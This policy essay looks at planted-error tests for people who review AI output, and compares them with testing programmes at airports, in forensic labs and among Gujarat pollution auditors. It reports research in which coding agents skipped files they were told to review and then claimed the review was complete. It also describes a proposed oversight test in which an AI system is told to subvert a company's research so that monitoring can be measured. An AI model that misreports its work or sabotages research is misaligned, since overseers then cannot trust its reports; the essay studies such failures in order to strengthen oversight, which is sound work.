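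Hunter and colleagues also suggested a trial to test whether drills are worth the money. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two drills with feedback. Comparing the groups would show whether drills reduce over-reliance and whether they also make people reject good advice. The trial would be cheap to run, but nobody appears to have published one.

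Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the output of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). A monitor who misses a canary could be given a break, different duties or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that a measure tends to become less reliable once people are judged by it.

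### What checkers miss

Two recent experiments used planted errors much as a reliance drill would. In one, published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, Rigissa Megalokonomou, Sofoklis Goulas and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos showed more than 1,300 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. They told a random half that a colleague had given the grade and the other half that an AI system had.

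Monash Business School's summary of the research, *AI blind spot*, reports that teachers corrected overly generous grades about equally often whether or not they believed the grades came from AI. They were less likely to correct an overly harsh grade if they believed it came from AI, which widened what the summary calls the grading fairness gap by 22 per cent. Megalokonomou's explanation is that people read strictness in an AI system as competence.

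Only the label differed, so the result cannot be due to AI errors being harder to spot. But the 22 per cent is a relative change, so it does not show how often teachers let a harsh grade stand. The result matters for designing drills, because if the researchers had planted only generous grades, they would have concluded that the AI label made no difference. The teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, so an employer would be unwise to exempt its most expert users from testing.

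The other experiment measured how many errors people catch. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an automatic check, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew the check covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, they could read it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

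They missed 43 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Silent defects | Fixed |
|---|---|
| All | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| First round of three tasks | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Second round, after participants saw their first results | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Task straight after a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
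| One correct task in between | 1 of 11 (9%) |

The improvement in the second round is the best available evidence that a drill with feedback works, but it is weak because everyone received the feedback and practice alone might have helped. Alertness after a visible failure seemed to fade within a single task, though that finding rests on 11 tasks by six people, and some defects were far harder than others (participants fixed 8 per cent of the hardest and 75 per cent of the easiest). If alertness fades that fast, one drill in 1,000 emails might do almost nothing to keep a doctor attentive.

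The miss rate of about 60 per cent is not a direct estimate for professional programmers. Only seven participants called themselves advanced, and they fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects, compared with 17 per cent among beginners. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. However, two-thirds of the tasks contained some kind of defect, probably far more than most reviewers meet at work. Since people miss rare errors more often, similar defects could be harder to catch in a real job.

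For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Developers who do this would miss the silent defects in the experiment, all of which had passed a test. Interviews with so few people, mostly at one company, cannot show how common the habit is.

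### Checking uses up the time that AI saves

Companies buy AI systems largely to save time, and careful checking uses up some of the time saved. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. If a programmer would have needed 15 minutes without AI, using it saves 4.2 minutes with the careful check and 9.2 with the quick one. A manager who counts only the time saved will therefore rate the less careful programmer more than twice as highly.

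When people check carefully, tests use up a larger share of the time saved. If one task in 50 is a test and takes 10.8 minutes, testing adds about 13 seconds per task, or 5 per cent of the 4.2 minutes saved. For the quick checker, it adds 7 seconds, just over 1 per cent of the time saved. Giving each person 100 tests of 10.8 minutes would take 18 hours, more than two working days. Tests using work that takes longer to check, such as a contract or a research report, would take far more time.

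*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and describes the same conflict with AI agents. An agent is useful because it can work by itself, so it loses much of its value if someone has to review every action. But if the user sees too little of what it does, a pause button or approval prompt gives only the appearance of supervision.

The amount of work to check can also grow faster than the number of people who check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company took until the tenth month to reach the target. By then, the volume of proposed changes was 3.1 times its level in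 early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

For every 100 changes proposed at the start, the company's figures work out roughly as follows:

| | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 100 | 310 |
| At least one human review | 89 | 211 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Software took over much of the rest, and the share of changes with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company measured completed changes, which captured the extra output but not the drop in human scrutiny per change.

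The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, which may mean that many of the earlier reviews had caught little. But reversals are a crude measure, as He and colleagues point out, because they miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Planted errors would have shown directly whether reviewers caught less as their workload doubled, but they would also have added to the queues of people who were already struggling to keep up.

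Other reviewers report similar pressure. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 per cent of 239 respondents said they had more code changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7 per cent called the increase moderate or significant. These are people's impressions, but they agree with what He and colleagues found in the company's records.

### How much human review a target needs

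An employer can save reviewers' time by sending them only the cases in which the AI system is unsure. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated how many cases that would be for 16 AI systems, in work for Scale AI, the data-labelling company. Each system answered 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient had developed kidney injury after a scan, and stated how confident it was. Answers above a chosen level of confidence went through automatically, and a clinician would check the others. The share of correct final answers is then:

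reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

The researchers chose a confidence threshold for each system on half the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify, a system had to show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 76 per cent of final answers would be correct.

| System | Accuracy without review | Share sent for review | Lowest accuracy after review that still qualifies |
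|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work because its stated confidence predicted its mistakes less well. For 1,000 cases, that is 96 extra reviews, which would take 32 hours at 20 minutes each. A buyer who compared only accuracy would overlook this substantial difference in workload.

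No clinician reviewed anything in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90 per cent of answers would be correct after review, and said that their results depend on it. The assumption is demanding. If Claude Sonnet 5 is right 72.5 per cent of the time overall, about 46 per cent of the answers it passes to clinicians are already correct. To reach 90 per cent, the clinicians would have to leave all of those alone and correct about four-fifths of the rest. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed 39 per cent of silent defects. Clinicians who know that the system was unsure would probably do better, but how much better is unknown.

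Three of the 15 qualifying systems, including GPT-5.4, would have failed if only 80 per cent of answers had been correct after review. An employer could measure the true figure by planting cases with known answers among those it sends for review. If the figure were 80 per cent, more review could raise reliability above that level only if the system's own accepted answers were more accurate than the clinicians'.

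### Incentives that have not produced drills

Hunter and colleagues expected organisations to adopt drills for financial, reputational and legal reasons. They also thought specialist firms might sell drills, as suppliers already sell simulated phishing. Two years later, there is no public sign of such a market.

Their financial argument was that insurers might charge less to organisations that manage the risk of AI errors well, and that suppliers of AI products might build in reliance drills if courts held them liable for accidents. No insurer has publicly offered a discount for such drills. Meanwhile, managers can count extra output every month, as at the company that He and colleagues studied, and a drill slightly reduces that output. The financial case should be strongest where one missed error could lead to a large claim, as in medicine.

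The reputational argument was that business partners and customers would want proof that people perform better with an AI system than without it. Some customers evidently want evidence of reliability, and Chatrath and colleagues designed their method to supply it. But a supplier using that method can produce a reassuring figure by assuming that reviewers do well, without testing any of them. A failed drill can also damage a supplier's reputation, because it leaves a record that outsiders might obtain.

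The legal argument rested on the European Union's AI Act, especially Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes Article 14 as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it.

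Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the systems operate.

Neither article requires anyone to test whether those people catch errors. A provider might find it hard to show that its design supports effective oversight without trying it on real users. A deployer could offer drill results as evidence of competence, but it could instead offer a training certificate, which is cheaper and cannot reveal that people miss errors. The old American rule on workplace drug testing, by contrast, stated how many blind samples employers had to send.

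The duties are not yet in force either. Under the Act as passed in 2024, they would have applied from 2 August 2026 to systems for listed purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Of the three incentives, this one could still grow, particularly if regulators or standards bodies decide that monitors must demonstrate their competence in practice.

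### Oversight tests as a measure for AI developers

Companies that develop AI systems also use them for their own research, so they have to check a growing volume of AI-written code and experiments. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far this automation has gone and whether oversight is keeping up. In one of these, an oversight test, a company would instruct an AI system to subvert the company's research in a controlled setting. The company would then report the percentage of attempts its oversight caught, overall and for each type of task.

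This is broader than a reliance drill, since it tests the company's whole system of oversight, which may include monitoring software as well as people. A score of 95 per cent could mean that the software caught nearly everything while the human reviewers caught nothing, so a useful report would give separate scores for each. It would also give the number of attempts, because if a company catches 19 out of 20, its true catch rate could be as low as about 75 per cent.

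Chan and colleagues rate the test's feasibility as low to moderate, because a company would have to build an isolated copy of its research environment, which would make the test less realistic. The test also cannot show whether an AI system would misbehave without being told to. Chan and colleagues expect that companies with good results might publish them selectively.

They also recommend a measure that needs no planted errors. A company would track what proportion of its AI-generated work turns out to have defects, and compare work that received different amounts of oversight. This would show which errors get past reviewers in practice, but only after somebody discovers them. Tracking and labelling all that work would take more effort than any other oversight measure they recommend to companies.

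The proposal does not oblige companies to run either test. The planted test is not among the measures that Chan and colleagues want companies, governments and outside researchers to concentrate on. For confidential reports to governments, they suggest four other measures, such as the number of real incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research. That choice is understandable, since a company can count incidents without building a test environment. But a company with poor oversight may record few incidents because it doesn't notice them.

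### Spending the money on something else

Many researchers who worry about inattentive checkers would redesign the job before testing the people who do it. Mitchell and colleagues include planted errors in a long list of measures, most of which make checking easier or less frequent. An employer could ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, limit what an agent may do without approval, group related actions for review together, or stop rewarding reviewers for speed. Passi and Singh add that people who oversee AI need the time and authority to act on what they find, and that the companies building and deploying agents should share the responsibility.

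These proposals make sense because a drill cannot fix a job that nobody could do well. If a reviewer has five minutes for a task that needs ten, a failed drill adds nothing to what is already obvious from the schedule, and retraining will not help. However, most of the proposals are as untested as the drills. An employer that redesigns the job would still need planted errors, or something like them, to find out whether people now catch more errors.

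Automated checks have the advantage of covering every item. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. In 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. An independent check could therefore have found neglected evidence in about 60 runs. Wang and colleagues favour separate AI judges that read this evidence, along with acceptance criteria that the agents cannot change once work has started.

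The study looked only at failures, so it cannot show how often such judges would raise false alarms. An AI system also did the analysis, and it may miss some of the same errors as the agents. Wang and colleagues cite other research in which coding agents skipped files they were asked to review in 68 per cent of runs. In most of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Automated reviewers therefore need planted-error tests too, and they are much easier to test than people because they cost little to run and do not get tired or resentful.

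Automated checks can look like a better investment than planted-error drills, even on cautious assumptions. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 errors a year and its human reviewers catch 40 per cent, so 600 get through. If drills raised the share caught to 50 per cent, 500 would get through. If an automated check instead removed half the errors before review, the reviewers might catch only 25 per cent of the remaining 500, since those errors would be rarer and probably harder to spot, but just 375 would get through.

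The calculation depends on knowing that reviewers catch 40 per cent of errors, and few employers have measured their reviewers' catch rate. An employer could get a usable estimate without a permanent programme by planting a few hundred errors across a department in a one-off test. If reviewers caught almost nothing, the employer could reasonably stop the routine review and spend those hours on the automated check, or on a slower examination of the few cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

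## What kept some programmes in place, and how to audit one

The checking of AI output is the only one of the six cases with no established testing programme. In the other five, organisations planted errors for years, with very different results:

| Case | Who pays | Who runs the tests | Who sees the results | What requires them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airport screening | TSA | Local staff, with some checks by headquarters | Local directors and headquarters | TSA's own policy | Tests continued, but results were often missing or too favourable |
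| Houston crime laboratory | The laboratory, mainly from city funds | Its quality division | Senior management and a public board | Nothing outside the laboratory | Still running, with about 30 per cent fewer tests |
| US transport drug testing | Employers | Employers, with bought samples | Employers | A federal regulation, until 2018 | Cut twice, then ended |
| Simulated phishing | Employers | Security departments and suppliers | Security departments, senior managers and auditors | Customers, security standards and official guidance | Still running, though the training barely helps |
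| Paid data labelling | Buyers, and workers who take unpaid entry tests | Platforms and buyers | Buyers, platforms and often workers | Platform rules and the buyer's own settings | Still running |
| Checking AI output | Nobody yet | Researchers, in experiments | Researchers | Nothing | No known routine programme |

Blind urine samples disappeared even though a federal regulation backed them, while gold questions have lasted without one. Buyers of labels pay for the tests and get better labels in return. Companies that send simulated phishing emails get a click rate and something to show their customers. Transport employers paid about $50 for each blind sample and saw little in return. The six cases differ in too many ways to prove that visible benefits kept programmes in place, but they do show weaknesses in each of the usual ways to protect a programme.

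### Six kinds of support

A legal minimum can keep tests going for a long time against the wishes of the people who pay for them. Transport employers had to send blind samples for 29 years, although many had asked to be excused. But the duty existed only in the Department of Transportation's own regulation, which the department could change within months. Houston's declared tests are less likely to be cut, because the laboratory's accreditation depends on them. Internal rules are weaker than regulation or accreditation. Despite TSA's policy on threat image projection, about 60 airports uploaded no results in 2013.

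None of the six programmes has a fully protected budget. The British arrangement with QinetiQ comes closest, because airport managers cannot send QinetiQ's staff to a busy checkpoint. Durham County's reviewers had no such protection and spent about three months on front-line casework. Money alone is not enough, though, since TSA's funding was fairly steady in the years when its test results went missing.

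The board of the Houston Forensic Science Center approves the laboratory's budget request and also hears about the tests. The center's published agenda for March 2026 put the vote on the 2027 budget just before the quality director's report. If the report had come first, board members could have asked before voting what it would cost to finish the overdue firearms tests.

Testers outside the line of command exposed inflated results at American airports. The Houston Forensic Science Center has a similar arrangement inside the laboratory. According to its quality manual, the quality director belongs to executive management, alongside the chief executive and the chief financial officer.

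But outsiders are not always stricter. Until 2010, a contractor also scored the screeners' annual certification exam, a declared test. Pass rates dropped when TSA staff took over the scoring, and officials told GAO that the new assessors were less flexible. Independence also doesn't guarantee that leaders will see the results. The homeland security inspector general's testers were the most independent of all, but a key finding from their recent covert tests reached nobody in TSA's leadership.

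Houston also has the strongest public reporting. The laboratory posts its board papers online before each meeting and broadcasts the meeting live, so anyone can find out that examiners analysed only one mock firearms case in 2025. Public reporting did not get the tests finished. Houston Forensic Science Center's January *Board Packet* (2026) records a quality specialist telling the board that the blind testing programme had exceeded expectations in both September and October. No member of the public spoke at the January meeting.

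TSA has a good reason to keep hit rates secret, because publishing them could help an attacker. It could still publish how many tests each group of airports planned and completed. GAO has already published the share of airports that sent no results, apparently without revealing anything about what screeners miss.

There is little evidence that insurers demand planted-error tests. Insurance guidelines encourage phishing training, but no insurer has publicly offered a discount for testing the people who check AI output.

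Contracts that pay for test time work well for gold questions, though data labellers often take entry tests unpaid. Such contracts could also be used in other work. For example, private companies screen passengers at some American airports under contract with TSA, and paying them separately for each completed test would leave them no reason to skip tests. But a payer that sees no use for a test will still drop it, as the drug-testing employers did.

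### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on getting honest reports from testers comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions in three seasons each year and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Auditors charged an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 to carry out. At that price, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

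*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a different audit system, tested with the regulator. The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to enter the new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

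Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat checks found that only 41 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the compliance rate that auditors reported was 29 percentage points higher than the rate the checks found. The new system reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent.

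Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the new one. The change therefore came from how the work was organised, not from finding more honest auditors.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28 per cent. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 per factory and benefits of about $7,300, but they count only part of what the factories spent on cleaning up.

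An airport director who tests their own checkpoints is in much the same position as a factory that hires its own auditor. The equivalent reform would send testers from a national pool to randomly chosen airports, pay them centrally, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. TSA tried parts of this, but never all of it for long.

Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that recommends that an employer change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. They regard repeat checks as a good substitute in Gujarat, because pollution there already varies unpredictably.

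The analogy is limited because Gujarat's auditors reported false figures to avoid losing business, whereas a screener who overlooks a gun has usually made a mistake. The experiment is therefore a better guide to managing the people who run tests than to managing operators. It also tested the four changes together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. Two years may also be too short for auditors and checkers to start colluding.

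In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, and charged factories a fixed fee. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) made random assignment a national rule in August 2025. It left audit fees to later guidelines, which is a risk because Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an honest audit. The auditors' listed duties also still include audits that the company itself assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

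### How to audit a testing programme

Suppose a company that inspects parcels reports that its operators caught 98 per cent of planted errors this year, up from 92 per cent three years ago. Its managers conclude that the operators have improved and propose halving the number of tests. An auditor could examine that claim with six checks:

| Check | Records to collect | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
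| Planned and completed tests | Tests planned, sent, completed and scored, by site and month | A site receives many tests but completes few |
| Missing data | The reason for each missing result | Most of the gaps come from one site, shift or machine |
| Difficulty | The type and age of each planted error, and how often people caught it before | The mix moves towards errors that nearly everyone catches |
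| Recognition | Operators' reports of suspected tests, and a sorting exercise | Operators can tell planted errors from real ones |
| Independent results | The same kinds of test, run by strangers | The independent hit rate is lower by more than chance would explain |
| Follow-up | What changed after each failure, and the result of a retest | Managers close cases without a retest |

The parcel company had planned 2,500 tests this year and has results for 2,000. The auditor should count completed tests and not just those sent out, because some go unfinished, as firearms cases did in Houston. The auditor should also count each site separately and in a way that allows comparison from year to year. When GAO examined American screeners' training, it found that completion rates at five airports had fallen by 15 to 26 percentage points in 2018, to well below the 90 per cent target, and that TSA officials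 did not know about the drop.

Operators caught 1,960 of the 2,000 planted errors that have results. The true hit rate is 78 per cent if they missed all 500 of the others, and 98 per cent if they caught them all. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide enough that the reason for the missing results matters. In this example, 400 of the missing results belong to one depot, where a new scanner cannot run the test software. The company knows almost nothing about how well that depot's operators detect errors, and the 98 per cent applies to the other sites.

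Next, the auditor sorts the tests by difficulty:

| | Three years ago | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors caught | 990 of 1,000 (99%) | 1,881 of 1,900 (99%) |
| Hard errors caught | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 79 of 100 (79%) |
| Reported hit rate | 92% | 98% |
| Hit rate with equal numbers of easy and hard errors | 92% | 89% |

The last row is the fair comparison. It gives easy and hard errors the same weight in both years:

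comparable hit rate = ½ × easy hit rate + ½ × hard hit rate

For this year, that is half of 99 plus half of 79, or 89 per cent. The reported rate rose by six points only because the company planted fewer hard errors. This may not have been deliberate. Hard errors take longer to make and cause more complaints, so staff may have stopped replacing them.

The evidence that the operators have become worse is weaker. The company planted only 100 hard errors this year, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hit rate on them runs from about 70 to 86 per cent, which includes the earlier 85. Planting so few also made it much harder for the company to notice a decline.

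The auditor needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on this year's operators. If an error counts as easy because most operators caught it, errors will seem to get easier whenever the operators improve. One solution is to keep a small set of planted errors out of normal use and show them each year to people from outside the company, together with a sample of the current ones. If the outsiders find the current errors easier than the reserved ones, the tests have changed.

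Changes in procedure matter as much as changes in the planted errors. In 2015, TSA began allowing screeners up to two practice runs at each practical task in their annual exam before the attempt that counted. Pass rates rose that year, and officials told GAO that the changes to the exam were the reason. A chart of those pass rates should show a break at 2015.

To find out whether operators recognise the tests, the auditor can mix 100 planted errors with 100 real ones and ask operators, away from their normal work, to identify which are planted. Guessing would produce about 100 correct answers. A score of 115 or more would be unlikely by chance, so something about the planted errors probably distinguishes them from real ones. If real errors are too rare for this, the auditor has to rely on operators' reports of suspected tests, which omit any suspicions they keep to themselves.

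For the independent check, strangers run 200 easy tests and 200 hard ones at randomly chosen sites. If operators catch 356 of the 400, or 89 per cent, the confidence interval is about 86 to 92 per cent. This result is far more informative than TSA's comparisons based on four local tests. The operators may be as good as they were three years ago or slightly worse, but they have almost certainly not improved by six points.

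Finally, the auditor follows up the 40 planted errors that operators missed this year. TSA used to send airports recommendations after each six-month round of local covert tests, but it did not require directors to carry them out, and it did not record whether they did. After GAO objected, TSA said it would retest airports 30 to 60 days after they submitted a plan for fixing a failure. A retest is the right standard, because a plan does not show that operators now catch the error.

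The parcel company's managers may still be right to run fewer tests. But they can't justify it by saying the operators improved, and they should first get tests working at the depot with the new scanner.

### Rules for cutting tests openly

Much of the damage in the six cases happened without anyone deciding to cut a test. Software stayed switched off, a target was lowered as output fell, and mock cases sat in a queue. Three rules would force someone to decide whether to keep a test.

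The organisation should first set a minimum number of completed tests for each team, based on what it needs to know rather than on last year's output, as in Houston. If completed tests stay below the minimum for two quarters, the organisation should automatically report the shortfall to the board, whatever the cause.

Anyone who wants to go below the minimum should give reasons in writing. They should state how much money the cut saves, who bears the loss if operators miss more errors, and what the organisation will no longer be able to detect. By the rule of three, for example, cutting a team's tests from 300 a year to 100 triples the miss rate that the team could plausibly have despite a perfect score. A temporary pause also needs an end date, because otherwise the tests restart only if somebody remembers them.

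A named person should then sign to accept the risk, after hearing from both the department that saves the money and the people who run the tests. The chief executive or a board member is a good choice, but the head of that department should not sign.

US federal agencies already follow a similar rule for AI. A White House memorandum of April 2025, summarised in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), requires them to manage the risks of high-impact AI systems. According to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, the minimum practices include human oversight, and an agency must publish any waiver with its justification. The memorandum does not tell agencies to plant errors, but its waiver rule would suit a testing programme well.

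Openness lets outsiders judge the reasons for cutting a test, though it may not save the test. The Department of Transportation defended its decision to end blind samples in public, so anyone can see how weak its answer on false negatives was. Outsiders cannot judge Houston's reduction because it was never explained.

A signature also creates legal risk, as a record of failed tests does. Some managers would rather let tests lapse quietly, and others would keep useless tests to avoid signing anything. The automatic report to the board deals with quiet lapses. Useless tests are a harder problem, though a manager who can point to an audit has less to fear from signing.

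### Two objections

Critics of mandatory tests argue that people will do the minimum and learn nothing. Gujarat's audits before the experiment are an example. A factory that failed to submit one could lose its water and electricity, so factories bought cheap reports, and the regulator rarely used them. A teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016) says manufacturers asked a court to scrap the scheme because the regulator had never acted on the reports. In 2010, the Gujarat High Court kept the audits and ordered the regulator to act on them, so that the data "does not collect dust in the archives".

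Simply requiring more checks may achieve little. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment in Gujarat, which doubled the rate of the regulator's own inspections at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. The extra visits brought inspections up to the prescribed minimum (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014, an earlier version of the paper), but compliance rose only slightly. The researchers' model suggests that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator could concentrate on the factories it suspected, visiting some up to ten times a year.

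But professional judgement also overlooks things, such as the faster airport lanes that TSA's covert tests largely left out. A sensible minimum would therefore include both random tests and tests aimed at suspected weaknesses. A company that runs 1,000 tests a year might assign 600 at random and target the other 400. It should calculate its hit rate from the random tests alone, because the targeted ones are meant to find failures.

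The objection that mandates encourage box-ticking is serious when a mandate counts only paperwork, but weaker against mandates in general, since Gujarat's audits became much more accurate while remaining compulsory. Abolishing the audits would have left the regulator with less information than the reformed system produced.

The other objection is that audits cost money and that somebody may want to audit the auditors. For the hypothetical $240,000 programme with two testing staff, an audit that took two people four weeks would cost about $15,000 at the same salaries. That is 6 per cent of the programme's yearly cost, or 3 per cent of its cost over two years if the audit is done every other year. Independent covert tests would add considerably more where each one needs a tester and a realistic object.

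A small organisation can limit its audit to two checks: comparing planned with completed tests, and listing the missing results. These take a spreadsheet and perhaps an afternoon, and would have found both the 60 airports that sent no results and Houston's stalled firearms tests.
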